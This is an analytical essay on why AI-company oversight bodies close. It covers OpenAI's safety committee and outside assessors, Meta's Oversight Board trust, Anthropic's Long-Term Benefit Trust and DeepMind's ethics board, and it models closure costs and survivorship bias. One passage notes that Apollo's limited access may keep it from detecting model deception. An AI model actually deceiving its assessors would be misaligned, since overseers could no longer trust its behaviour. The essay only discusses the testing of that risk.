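Secrecy is a reasonable concern, because internal messages contain personal information and trade secrets as well as safety discussions. But assessors work on site partly so that a company can show them sensitive material on machines it controls, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, points out. The paper recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and the same access for assessors as for employees who do similar work. By these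 standards, OpenAI's pilots are short and give assessors too little access, although the route to the board committee is a strength.

The limits on Apollo's access may affect its results. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. If so, a report that found no deception would not be evidence that there was none.

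OpenAI had signaled some of its conditions in September, when it published seven principles for assessors, which included giving the company time to fix problems before findings were published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay makes sense for a security weakness that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how managers made a decision.

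Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but he argued that the pilots did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and did not mention the pledge. The Superalignment team had a similar experience with its computing power.

### Google and Axon compared

The same six questions apply to the successors at Google and Axon. Google's center for responsible AI took in the Ethical AI team in 2021, and Axon's Ethics and Equity Advisory Council followed the ethics board that collapsed in 2022. The table compares each new body with the one it followed, which for OpenAI is the Superalignment team.

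| Question | OpenAI's committee | OpenAI's assessors | Google's center | Axon's council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task? | No, it reviews models and procedures | In part, for weeks or months | Largely, along with other work | In part, for a limited number of products |
| Equal powers? | Greater, it can halt a release | About equal, they can report but not block | About equal, study and advice | About equal, advice only |
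| Comparable staff and money? | No known staff of its own | Small specialist teams | More people | Not known |
| Independent of executives? | Partly | Outside employers, but OpenAI controls access | No, its head reported to Jeff Dean | Less than before, an executive leads it |
| Access to information? | Briefings, reports and staff | More than earlier outside testers, less than employees | Internal access, as before | Not known |
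| Duty to publish? | None known | Reports planned, with redactions | None known | No public reports after a year |

A successor should also fix what made its predecessor fail, but the three companies mostly improved something else. Google gave its center more people, but the Ethical AI team's main problem was that its leaders could lose their jobs after a dispute over criticism. Axon's old board complained that the company had not properly consulted it, and a year later the new council had no published rule on when Axon must consult it. Superalignment lacked computing power, and OpenAI responded with a committee of directors. OpenAI does give the assessors computing power, but only for a short time.

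### Learning or buying time

The history of OpenAI's committee gives some support to the view that replacement bodies show companies learning from their mistakes. Critics objected to Altman's membership, and he left the committee within four months. The committee went from advising to delaying releases and then to halting them, and it later gained a member who says publicly that OpenAI is not on track to make the risks acceptable. The company also let outsiders in after an incident, though they might have helped it understand the incident sooner.

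The more skeptical view is that a new body helps a company delay scrutiny after a scandal. The committee appeared days after Superalignment ended, Axon introduced its council three months after the resignations, and Altman made his pledge about assessors while the public was still alarmed by the break-in. An announcement gives reporters something new to write about and lets executives answer criticism by asking people to wait for the new body's work.

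Restoring trust quickly can also make the next breach less expensive. In the earlier example, the public's trust in a safety team was worth $10 million a year, and the company accepted a $40 million delay because overruling the team would have destroyed that trust permanently. If a new council can restore the trust after one year, overruling the team loses the company only about $10 million, so it has much less reason to accept the delay. People who trust a successor as soon as a company announces it therefore make it easier for the company to overrule its safety team.

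The timing doesn't show which view is right, because a scandal both exposes faults and creates a need for good publicity. Actions a company takes without publicity are better evidence. OpenAI got no obvious publicity from the committee's two formal delay requests until Kolter described them in court, so they support the view that the committee does real work. Kolter is the committee's own chair, but he testified under oath. The growth of the committee's powers is weaker evidence of learning, since state officials had to negotiate some of them.

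The limits on the assessors' access support the skeptics, because the November terms were narrower than the September promise. But a company may reasonably start with a small trial, and OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details. If OpenAI then lets assessors talk to employees in confidence and publish findings about internal models, it will have fixed two of the pilots' main faults, possibly under less public pressure to do so.

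## What makes a body costly to remove

OpenAI's outside assessors leave after a few weeks or months, and the company decides whether to invite them back. Its board safety committee is harder to remove because two state attorneys general negotiated some of its powers. This difference matters most when following a body's judgment would hurt the company. A company that considers only the harm to itself will keep a body through a dispute if removing it would do more harm than doing what it asks.

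### The cost condition

A company that removes an ethics or safety body can face legal fees and penalties, and it can lose money it has already committed, the trust of customers and investors, and employees who leave in protest. It keeps the body as long as these losses together are greater than what it would lose by following the body's judgment.

Suppose a company has a release council that reviews every new model. Closing it would cost $5 million in legal fees and severance, $20 million to replace researchers who quit, and $15 million in lost business, so *K* is $40 million. In an ordinary year, the council's requests cost the company $3 million. If the company discounts the future at 10% a year, all future ordinary requests cost $30 million in today's money. That is less than *K*, so executives have no financial reason to close the council, even if they find it tiresome.

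For five years the company follows every recommendation. In the sixth, the council makes its first expensive request, to hold back the company's most important model for three months, which would cost $300 million. Closing the council would cost only $40 million, and the company would avoid both that loss and the $30 million that later requests would cost. The company closes the council, even though its members are as competent as before and the executives are no more hostile.

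The five quiet years showed only that removing the council cost more than the requests the company had already accepted.

The company also has other ways out of the dispute. Suppose it signs a contract that adds $300 million to the cost of closing the council:

| Way out | Cost without the contract | Cost with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Close the council | $40 million | $340 million |
| Release the model over its objection | $25 million | $25 million |
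| Withhold the test results it needs | $10 million | $10 million |

The council is now too hard to close, but the company can still ignore it or keep it uninformed. Entrenchment works only if it makes the easiest way to avoid the body's oversight harder, and most real arrangements protect a body's legal existence better than its influence.

Staff departures can also weaken a body. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but the staff revolt made it much harder to uphold that decision than to reverse it.

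Some executives will accept an expensive delay because they think it is right. Making a body hard to remove matters if those executives change their minds or are replaced.

### Money in a trust: Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board decides whether particular posts on the company's platforms should stay up. In October 2019 the company, then called Facebook, created a Delaware trust to fund it. Meta first put in $130 million and later promised another $150 million, according to the Oversight Board.

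A trust normally has beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse the money. Delaware also allows a trust that serves a purpose and has no beneficiaries. The founder of such a trust can divide the trustees' roles and adjust their duties to suit the purpose (Business Law Today, 2019). Meta's trust owns a company that runs the Oversight Board. The trustees oversee the budget and formally appoint and remove board members (Facebook, *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board*, 2019).

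Members of Facebook's Oversight Board have unusually clear protection from dismissal. During a public consultation, people worried that Facebook would be able to remove them. In its report on the consultation, Facebook (2019) confirmed that only the trustees would have that power. The trustees can remove a member early for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content.

Meta can't take back the money it has put into the Oversight Board's trust, though closing the board would save it any money it had planned to add. The current trust agreement makes the trust irrevocable (Oversight Board, 2026). If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer serve its purpose, the remaining money goes to organizations that protect free expression.

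The main gap is future funding. The agreement obliges Meta to add funds only for certain insurance premiums. The trustees can recommend a larger contribution, but Meta may refuse it "in its sole and absolute discretion".

Meta also has a good deal of influence over the trustees, who earn at least $200,000 a year. It appoints them and chooses their chair. A trustee's first term lasts two years and later ones last three. Meta can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during the last six months of any term and again early in each later term. The published agreement garbles the length of that early period as "sixtwelve (612) months". If it is six months, Meta can tell a trustee to resign during a third of every three-year term, and if it is twelve, during half.

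In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told board members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Platformer's sources said Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly that year and had signaled more cuts in 2027 and 2028. Staff expected another round of layoffs. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board, which reduces its influence without changing its legal status.

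The following month, Meta and the Oversight Board announced new funding. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the board's co-chair, Carozza, wrote that the money would secure operations through 2028 and that Meta had promised to keep referring difficult cases. Neither side announced the amount, but MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* cites a Reuters figure of $13 million, a tenth of the first contribution.

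The board could depend less on Meta if it found other customers, and it wants to work with AI companies. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, reports that this would require changes to the board's legal documents and that Meta had not moved forward with them. The trustees can't amend the trust agreement without Meta's consent. That requirement might protect the board from careless changes, but it also lets Meta block another source of income.

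The trust has still achieved something. The board issued more than 300 policy recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and MediaPost reports that Meta carried out about 75% of them. In October 2026, after the funding cuts, the co-chairs published an Oversight Board (2026) statement on elections that discussed Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account. Members might have kept quiet if they could lose their seats for criticizing the company.

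Meta promised to follow its Oversight Board's decisions only on individual posts, and it treats the board's policy recommendations as advice. Most of the decisions on posts required little of the company. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end fact-checking by outside organizations in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticized it for acting hastily. The trust that protected the board's members and money gave them no say in this change, one of the largest to the rules they were interpreting.

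### Votes for directors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave an outside group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a special class of shares called Class T that lets the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangement insulates the trustees from any financial interest in the company.

A company's directors can replace the chief executive, set up a safety committee or stop a launch, so whoever elects most of them has the final say over the people who could close any other oversight body. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a five-member board on which the trust would elect one director at first, then two, and eventually a majority of three.

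By October 2026, Anthropic's board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong writer loops (2026), notes that it had filled only three. Other shareholders had elected three more directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. While the seventh seat stayed empty, the trust's directors could not outvote the others. The trustees already had the power to change this by appointing a fourth director.

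The rules for changing the trust are harder to establish. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique from the trust's early years, pointed to a provision that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust's legal designers had called this "a kind of failsafe". The critique also noted that those entitled to enforce the trust agreement include the company and groups of long-standing stockholders, who may be the people the trustees need to restrain.

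How much protection this leaves depends on the size of the majority required and on who holds the shares. If changing the trust takes 85% of the votes, an investor with 16% can block the change. If it takes two-thirds, a few large investors and the founders might be able to change it quickly. A 2024 post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found the voting threshold in the company's founding document. By October 2026, according to loops, that document no longer contained any way for other shareholders to override the trust. Loops presumed that the trust agreement still contained one, but Anthropic has not published it.

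Anthropic is now preparing to sell shares to the public, which will change the balance again. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve special voting shares for its founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26, sets out how the classes of shares will work:

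- Class T, held by the trust, "generally" elects and removes a majority of the directors, but has no vote on other matters that go to stockholders.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company of the seven founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
- Class E goes to employees other than the founders and votes only on "certain limited matters".
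- Class A is the ordinary share that the public will buy, with one vote each.

This protects the trust from outside investors, who could not outvote the founders even if they bought every Class A share, but it offers less protection from the founders and employees themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that they can overrule the trust if they act together, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

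Overruling the trust would still be difficult, because it would be a public act that needed the cooperation of many employees, some of whom joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety. But employees also own stock or hope to, so they would lose money if a delay lowered the share price. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) pointed out in mid-November, before the sale, that new pressure for profits would test the company's commitment. The trust is not known to have removed a director over a safety dispute, so nobody has yet seen whether the founders would accept such a decision.

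### A promise in a sale: DeepMind's ethics board

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried to secure oversight when they had the most bargaining power. When Google bought the company in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal.

A seller can sue if the buyer breaks a promise in a sale agreement. In 2019, the Economist's magazine *1843* reported that DeepMind and Google had signed a separate Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. The agreement would reportedly give the board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created. On paper, this was far more power than Axon or Google gave their outside advisers.

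Google never published the agreement or the names of the board's members, and the board reportedly met only once, in 2015. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks without granting it. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

The contract was hard to enforce, and better drafting could only partly fix that. Usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and after the sale the sellers worked for the buyer, Google. A founder who sued over the ethics board would have risked the laboratory's budget and his own job. He would also have had trouble proving a loss, because a court can't easily put a monetary value on a board's failure to meet. The public, whom the board was meant to protect, could not sue because it was not a party.

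The sellers could have asked for a schedule of meetings, a published list of members, and a right for an independent charity to enforce the agreement. They could also have set a sum that Google would owe if it broke its promise, although courts may refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the harm. Google might have rejected these terms or paid less for the company, but the founders would then have learned before the sale how much Google valued the promise.

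### Outside enforcers and legal duties

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, can enforce the commitments they negotiated on OpenAI's safety committee, so the directors can't abolish its powers by a vote alone. But the attorneys general must learn of a breach and decide that it is worth contesting, and voters may replace either of them with someone less interested.

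Laws apply even to companies that never needed a regulator's approval. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with extremely large amounts of computing power, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and describe the internal governance that ensures they do.

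SB 53 protects a safety body's function more than the body itself. A company can close its safety team and still obey the law if other people do the work described in its framework. But if the framework gives a particular committee a role, the company can't drop that committee quietly, because it must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would hardly affect the invented company's decision about a $300 million delay. Bad publicity would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

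The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to assign responsibility for overseeing and managing the most serious risks, and to have someone check that this works. They also promise the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Superalignment team lacked enough computing power, but the code concerns risks from models on the European market and would not guarantee chips for long-term research.

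The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but the AI Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $30 billion, the maximum is $900 million. If a delay would cost that company $300 million, it would expect to save money by breaking the rules as long as it thought the chance of the maximum fine was below one in three. The Commission would also have to show that the company broke a legal duty, and overruling an internal council may not break one.

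Both systems protect employees who report risks. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against staff who handle the most serious safety risks when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger or that it has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates.

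The law also makes it easier to prove that a stated reason for a firing is a pretext. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the firing, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. To do so, a company would have to produce the kind of records that Google and OpenAI kept private.

The protection has limits that would matter in a case like Tomek Korbak's. SB 53's list of recipients does not include an outside research group such as METR. The act also protects reports of serious danger, not ordinary disagreements about whether a model needs another month of tests. The EU's whistleblower directive, which began to cover breaches of the AI Act in August 2026, also protects contractors and allows public disclosure in some cases. But the person still has to report a breach of the law, and a safety researcher's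 most useful warning may come before any breach has occurred.

### Designs that combine several protections

Research on ethics boards and internal audit suggests ways to cover some of these gaps. One is to choose a legal structure that makes a board's members harder to remove. A company can sign contracts with individual advisers, as Axon did, or with a separate organization that appoints them. The second arrangement takes longer to set up, but the company can't remove a troublesome adviser by declining to renew one contract.

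Internal auditors have long had to judge the managers who employ them. Their professional standards ask the board of directors to approve the chief auditor's appointment, pay and removal, as well as the department's charter and budget. The standards also require qualified outsiders to review the department at least once every five years. A safety team could have the same arrangement. Its head would still work closely with the research managers, but those managers could not cut the team's computing power or dismiss its leader after a disagreement.

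Disputes that reach the directors need a different safeguard, such as an agreement with an outside funder or regulator that the directors will explain in writing any decision to overrule the safety team. A company could also test the team's power with a yearly drill, in which the team orders a halt to a training run and the company checks whether the run stops.

A fund that the company must keep large enough to cover several years of expenses would protect a body better than a large single gift. Suppose a body costs $20 million a year and the agreement requires the fund to hold at least $60 million. If the company stopped paying during a dispute, the body would still have three years to finish its work, publish its findings and look for other support. Meta's trust has no such minimum, which is why its members were negotiating over their future more than two years before the money was due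 to run out.

### The case against entrenchment

A body that is hard to remove is also hard to correct when its members are wrong. For example, a release council might hold back an update for two months because the new model is better at hacking, even though the update would also fix a flaw that criminals are already exploiting. If nobody can overrule the council, the delay harms the people the council was meant to protect.

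A company may also capture the body by filling it with friends, as Meta could try to do with its trustees, and then claim that it is independent. A political movement or a large donor could capture it the same way. Entrenchment makes capture worse because whoever controls the seats also becomes hard to remove.

Even good members' knowledge can become outdated. Axon's ethics board was willing to reconsider face recognition if the technology improved, but a less open-minded board with permanent seats might have defended its old conclusion long after the evidence stopped supporting it. This problem is especially serious in AI, because someone who understood the leading models three years ago may know little about how today's agents fail.

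Another objection is that trustees who choose their own successors answer to almost nobody, whereas executives answer to directors, and directors answer to shareholders and the courts. Anthropic's stockholder failsafe looks like a loophole to people worried about profit, but it is also the only known remedy if the trustees behave foolishly.

These objections are stronger against a power to forbid something permanently than against a power to delay it. A company can release a model three months late, but it can't recall one that outsiders have already copied. Delay also harms people, such as patients waiting for a drug that the model might help find. But a mistaken delay usually ends when someone notices the mistake, so a power to delay is safer to entrench than a power to forbid.

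**Fixed terms** bring in members with current knowledge and limit the damage a bad member can do. They protect independence only if the company doesn't control renewal, because an adviser who wants another term has a reason to be agreeable as the current one ends. A non-renewable term of five or six years avoids this, and staggering the terms keeps the company from replacing everyone at once.

**Removal for stated cause** lets a company remove someone who is dishonest or never attends, without letting it punish an unwelcome opinion. The Oversight Board's rule is a good model because it specifies the forbidden reason as well as the permitted ones, but it works only if somebody other than the company's executives judges the evidence. Incompetence is harder to handle. Unless it counts as a cause, incompetent members stay until their terms end, but counting it means that critics of a decision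 will call the members incompetent.

**Published reasons** put pressure on both the body and the company. A body that has to explain a delay can't easily rely on vague unease, and a company that overrules it has to answer an argument in public. Some details would help attackers or competitors, but the body could publish a summary and give the rest to a regulator. Publishing only works if readers care and the reasons appear in time. Axon's board did not publish its reasons on the armed drone in time.

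A waiting period would answer much of the case against entrenchment, because the company could still close a body that had become useless or harmful. It could close the body for any reason after a year's notice, but the body would keep its powers over every case already before it. In the invented example, closing the release council would no longer avoid the $300 million delay. Closing it would cost the company $40 million and save less than $30 million on later requests, so the company would have no financial reason to do it during the dispute.

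Someone outside the company would have to enforce the notice period, or executives could ignore it too. A company that planned ahead could also give notice a year before its most important launch, when reporters would have no dispute to cover.

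## Do the cases show that self-created bodies do not last?

As far as outsiders know, none of the oversight bodies that AI companies have closed had a protected fund or a right to a year's notice. Most of those with known dates lasted less than five years. The table lists twelve endings or major changes by date.

| Body | Created | Ended or changed | Lifetime | Trigger | Who decided | Manner of ending | What became of the function |
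|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory council | March 2019 | April 2019 | 9 days | Staff petition against a member | Google | Dissolution | Google consulted outsiders on particular questions |
| Google's Ethical AI team | Before 2020 | February 2021 | Not known | Dispute over a paper, then loss of both leaders (grounds disputed) | Google | Absorption into a larger center | Continued under a new head |
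| Axon's ethics board | 2018 | June 2022 | About 4 years | Plan for armed drones in schools | Nine members, by resigning | Bypass, then collapse | A new council advises on some products |
| Meta's Responsible Innovation team | Not known | September 2022 | Not known | Not known | Meta | Absorption | Most members joined product teams |
| Twitter's machine learning ethics team | 2021 | November 2022 | Under 2 years | New owner and mass layoffs | Twitter, under Elon Musk | Dissolution | No known successor |
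| Microsoft's ethics and society team | By 2020 | March 2023 | Over 2 years | Pressure for speed, then layoffs | Microsoft | Absorption, hollowing out, dissolution | Partly moved to product teams (extent disputed) |
| Meta's Responsible AI team | 2019 | November 2023 | About 4 years | Shift of staff to generative AI | Meta | Absorption | Most members joined the generative AI group |
| Google's Responsible Innovation team | By late 2018 | January 2024 | About 5 years | Not known | Google | Absorption | Most reviewers moved to trust and safety |
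| OpenAI's Superalignment team | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | Both leaders resigned | OpenAI | Absorption | Some research continued elsewhere |
| OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | Not known | October 2024 | Not known | Its leader resigned | OpenAI | Dissolution | Other teams do part of it, by a director's account |
| OpenAI's Mission Alignment team (borderline) | September 2024 | Early 2026 | About 16 months | Not known | OpenAI | Absorption | Seven members moved to other teams |
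| OpenAI's Preparedness team | October 2023 | July 2026 (disputed) | About 2¾ years, if it ended | Streamlining before a share sale | OpenAI | Absorption (disputed) | Continues under a leader for each risk |

DeepMind's ethics board is missing because it reportedly met only once and nobody has given a date for its end.

The number of dissolved bodies depends on definitions, even for a single company. TNW counted three safety structures that OpenAI had taken apart: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Preparedness. Accepting OpenAI's denial about Preparedness reduces the count to two, while adding Mission Alignment to TNW's list raises it to four. There is some reason to add Mission Alignment, because OpenAI had described the team's work as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*), though no public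 account shows the team doing that work.

### The argument from the cases

A pessimist could reason from the table in four steps:

1. A company can end an oversight body that it created whenever it wants.
2. It does so when the body becomes costly.
3. The known cases are typical of such bodies.
4. Therefore, bodies that companies create for themselves are not durable.

The first premise is true of every internal team in the table. It is less true of bodies with outside protection, such as Meta's Oversight Board and OpenAI's safety committee. Axon's board is a different kind of exception because its members ended it themselves. So the premise describes what happens by default, but a company can choose to give up some of this freedom.

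### Whether cost explains the closures

The second premise is hard to test. None of the public accounts shows a company closing a whole body to escape one recommendation. Axon came closest, but it bypassed its board rather than closing it. If "costly" also covers salaries, executives' time and slower launches, the premise is almost trivially true, because a company that closes any team has presumably decided that the team isn't worth the money and time it takes.

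A more useful version of the claim predicts that oversight bodies are more likely to close than other teams in the same company, especially after they object to something or shortly before a major launch. The same closures could have several other causes, most commonly a general layoff.

*Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) describes reductions in ethics teams at Meta, Microsoft, Google, Twitter and Amazon's streaming service Twitch during a period when technology companies laid off more than 300,000 people. Google called the report about its own teams inaccurate. Layoffs are a poor explanation for the closure of Meta's Responsible Innovation team, which had about two dozen people. Meta disbanded it in September 2022, two months before announcing 11,000 layoffs, and said most of the team's members still worked at the company.

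Even in a general layoff, some jobs are at greater risk than others. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, analyzed more than 600 companies that were laying people off and found that jobs in diversity, equity and inclusion had a churn rate of 33%, compared with 21% for other jobs (Fortune, 2023). Like ethics staff, diversity staff advise on other people's decisions and seldom bring in revenue. But churn normally includes people who resign as well as those laid off, and nobody has published the same comparison for AI ethics jobs.

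### Twitter's ethics team and the layoffs of November 2022

Twitter formed its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team in 2021. Twitter described the team's task as assessing unintended harms from the company's algorithms and helping decide which problems to tackle first. The team's head, Rumman Chowdhury, launched a contest for outsiders to find bias in an algorithm. The team also found evidence of racial bias in the software that automatically cropped users' photos, and Twitter stopped using the software.

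Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022. On the evening of November 3, the company began layoffs that were reportedly expected to cut about half of its roughly 7,500 employees. According to Gizmodo, Kristian Lum, a member of the ethics team, wrote that all but one of the team's members had lost their jobs.

The team lost nearly everyone while the company lost about half. Whether this shows that Musk targeted the team depends on how Twitter chose whom to dismiss. If a company picked half its employees at random, a team of twelve would lose at least eleven people in only about one in 315 layoffs. But companies often cut whole teams. If Twitter had closed half its teams, each would have had a 50% chance of being cut, and the loss of this one would be weak evidence that Musk targeted it.

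Meta's layoffs that same month show that companies do cut teams this way, even teams that are not internal critics. Meta laid off 13% of its workforce, including an entire 50-person research team called Probability that worked on machine learning infrastructure, VentureBeat reported. Seventeen of the team's members applied AI to chip design and compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a machine.

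Events before and after the layoffs are better evidence of targeting. According to a Wired report that Bove summarizes, the team knew before the purchase that Musk intended to eliminate it, and hurried to publish months of research. Twitter also laid off its whole human rights team. In December it dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers, telling members by email that the council was no longer "the best structure" for outside advice, according to GigaLaw's *Twitter Dissolves Trust and Safety Council as Musk Criticizes Members* (2022). Dismissing outside advisers probably saved very little money, so cost-cutting explains that decision poorly.

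The two sources disagree about timing. Bove says the ethics team was closed days before the mass layoffs, which would make the closure look more deliberate, while Gizmodo describes it as the first step of the layoffs. Gizmodo's account is probably more reliable because it appeared the next day and drew on posts by the people affected. On balance, Musk seems to have had the team in mind, and the layoffs let him close it without a separate explanation.

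One would not have expected this from his views on AI. Less than five months later, he signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause their most advanced work for six months because of its dangers. A chief executive may sincerely worry about AI and still see no use for an ethics team that someone else set up.

### Commercial pressure, protest and departures

Outside the Twitter case, the table's triggers fall into three groups, though some belong to more than one.

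*Commercial pressure* is best documented at Microsoft, where an executive blamed the demand for speed in a recording. It is plausible at Meta, which moved its responsible AI staff to the group building its newest products. The evidence at OpenAI is mixed. The company was preparing a share sale when it reorganized Preparedness, and Sam Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. But according to TNW, OpenAI also closed Sora, its video app, under the same policy, so safety staff were not the only people affected. A fair test would compare how many safety and non-safety teams OpenAI closed that year.

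Staff protest ended only one of the twelve bodies, Google's advisory council. A larger protest at Google failed to bring back the Ethical AI team's leader. Two episodes can't establish a rule, but they are a reason not to list staff protest as a general threat to these bodies.

*Departures of leaders* came just before the end of Superalignment and AGI Readiness, but they are not always a separate cause from commercial pressure. Jan Leike left Superalignment partly because of OpenAI's commercial priorities, so pressure led to his resignation, which led to the team's closure. A departure is also not enough to close a team. Preparedness lost its first head and then another, and OpenAI appointed successors each time. A company's decision not to replace a leader therefore needs its own explanation.

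The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Companies close these bodies when they want to use the staff or money elsewhere or to move faster on something else, and they may do so without disagreeing with the body.

### Why reported endings mislead

All twelve cases are in the table because something happened to them. Reporters write about a team when a company closes it, but rarely when it keeps reviewing products, so a list compiled from news reports will leave out most of the teams that survive.

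Suppose companies set up 100 bodies on the same day, and each has a 10% chance of ending every year. About 10 end in the first year, 9 of the remaining 90 in the second, and so on. By the end of the fifth year, 41 have ended, after 2.3 years on average, and 59 are still running. The expected life of all 100 is about 9.5 years, but somebody who studied only the 41 that ended might conclude that such bodies last a little over two years.

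The share still running after *t* years is 0.9 to the power *t*, which gives 59% after five years. The expected life is 1 divided by −ln(0.9). The same formulas with other yearly chances show how little the closed bodies reveal:

| Yearly chance of ending | Ended within 5 years, out of 100 | Average age at ending, for those | Expected life of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 | 2.4 years | 19.5 years |
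| 10% | 41 | 2.3 years | 9.5 years |
| 30% | 83 | 1.8 years | 2.8 years |

The expected life in the first row is seven times that in the last, but the average age of the closed bodies differs by only about seven months. Eight of the twelve real cases, including the disputed one, have a usable lifetime, and those lifetimes average about two and a half years. That average could come from a group of bodies that usually last two decades or from one where most are gone in three years.

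A better estimate also counts the survivors' years. The eight closed bodies existed for a total of about 20 years. Meta's Oversight Board, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's safety committee have not closed, and they add about 13 more. That makes eight closures in 33 combined years of existence, or about one every four years. Finding just five more survivors with three years each would change the estimate to one every six years. Candidates include Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which outlived the 2023 layoffs, and Axon's second council. Because five omissions could change the estimate by half, it is too fragile to support the third premise.

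The known survivors are also a biased sample. The three survivors in the calculation have legal protections that few internal teams have, so their survival is weak evidence that an ordinary team would last. Microsoft's office is a more relevant case because executives could close it as easily as they closed the ethics and society team.

Other omissions make the record look better than it is. A company can create a committee, ignore it and let it stop meeting without any reporter noticing. A body that loses influence gradually also has no closing date to record. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that people at OpenAI who focused on the safety of advanced AI were "being increasingly marginalized". If he was right, they were losing influence while their teams still counted as survivors. Some closures get attention only because of other news. Pease's *Meta Dissolves Responsible AI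 Team Amidst OpenAI Shakeup* discussed Meta's decision alongside the leadership crisis at OpenAI that week, and a similar reorganization in a quieter month might have passed unnoticed.

Nobody knows whether the cases leave out more bodies that survived or more that closed. At large companies, unreported survivors probably outnumber unreported closures, because employees talk to reporters and a closure is news. At small companies, both go unreported.

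### How long ordinary corporate units last

A short life may be normal for any kind of corporate team. In *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital*, Ma identified 381 divisions that industrial companies set up between 1980 and 2006 to invest in startups. The 2006 cutoff left enough time to observe the divisions' whole lives, which avoids the problem with the list of AI cases. Their median life was about four years and the average was six.

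A steady yearly chance of about 16% that a body ends would produce almost exactly those two figures. By the rough count above, AI oversight bodies end once for every four years of existence and venture divisions once for every six. A handful of surviving bodies missing from the count could explain the difference.

Ma also sensibly dated a division's end to when its parent company stopped making new investments, regardless of what happened to the division's name. For an ethics body, the equivalent would be the last time it examined a new product. By that measure, DeepMind's board may have ended in 2015, and Microsoft's team may have ended when it was down to seven people, months before the company eliminated it.

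However, the reasons for closing differ. Venture divisions were set up because the parent company had become less inventive, and they tended to close when its inventiveness recovered. A change of chief executive did not explain the closures. Twitter's ethics team disappeared within days of a change of owner, and nobody claimed that Twitter's algorithms had stopped causing harm.

Companies reorganize often. McKinsey's *The secrets of successful organizational redesigns* reports that 82% of surveyed executives had been through a significant reorganization at their current company. Of those, 70% said the latest had taken place within two years, which is about 57% of all respondents. These figures may be too high, because McKinsey sells advice on reorganizing and executives who have been through a reorganization may be more likely to respond. Still, an ethics team that goes five years without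 one would be unusual.

The risk also varies over time. Girod and Whittington (2015), in *Change escalation processes and complex adaptive systems*, studied changes at large US industrial companies from 1989 to 2004. They found that many small, routine changes in a short period (adding, merging or deleting units) made a restructuring of the whole company more likely. The steady 10% in the invented example is therefore too simple. A safety team at a company that has reorganized three times in a year is probably at greater risk than its age would suggest, and OpenAI's teams were in roughly that position in 2026.

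### Surviving a conflict

A body's lifetime alone can't measure its durability, because it may never have had a serious conflict with its company. A better measure would be the share of such conflicts that bodies survived.

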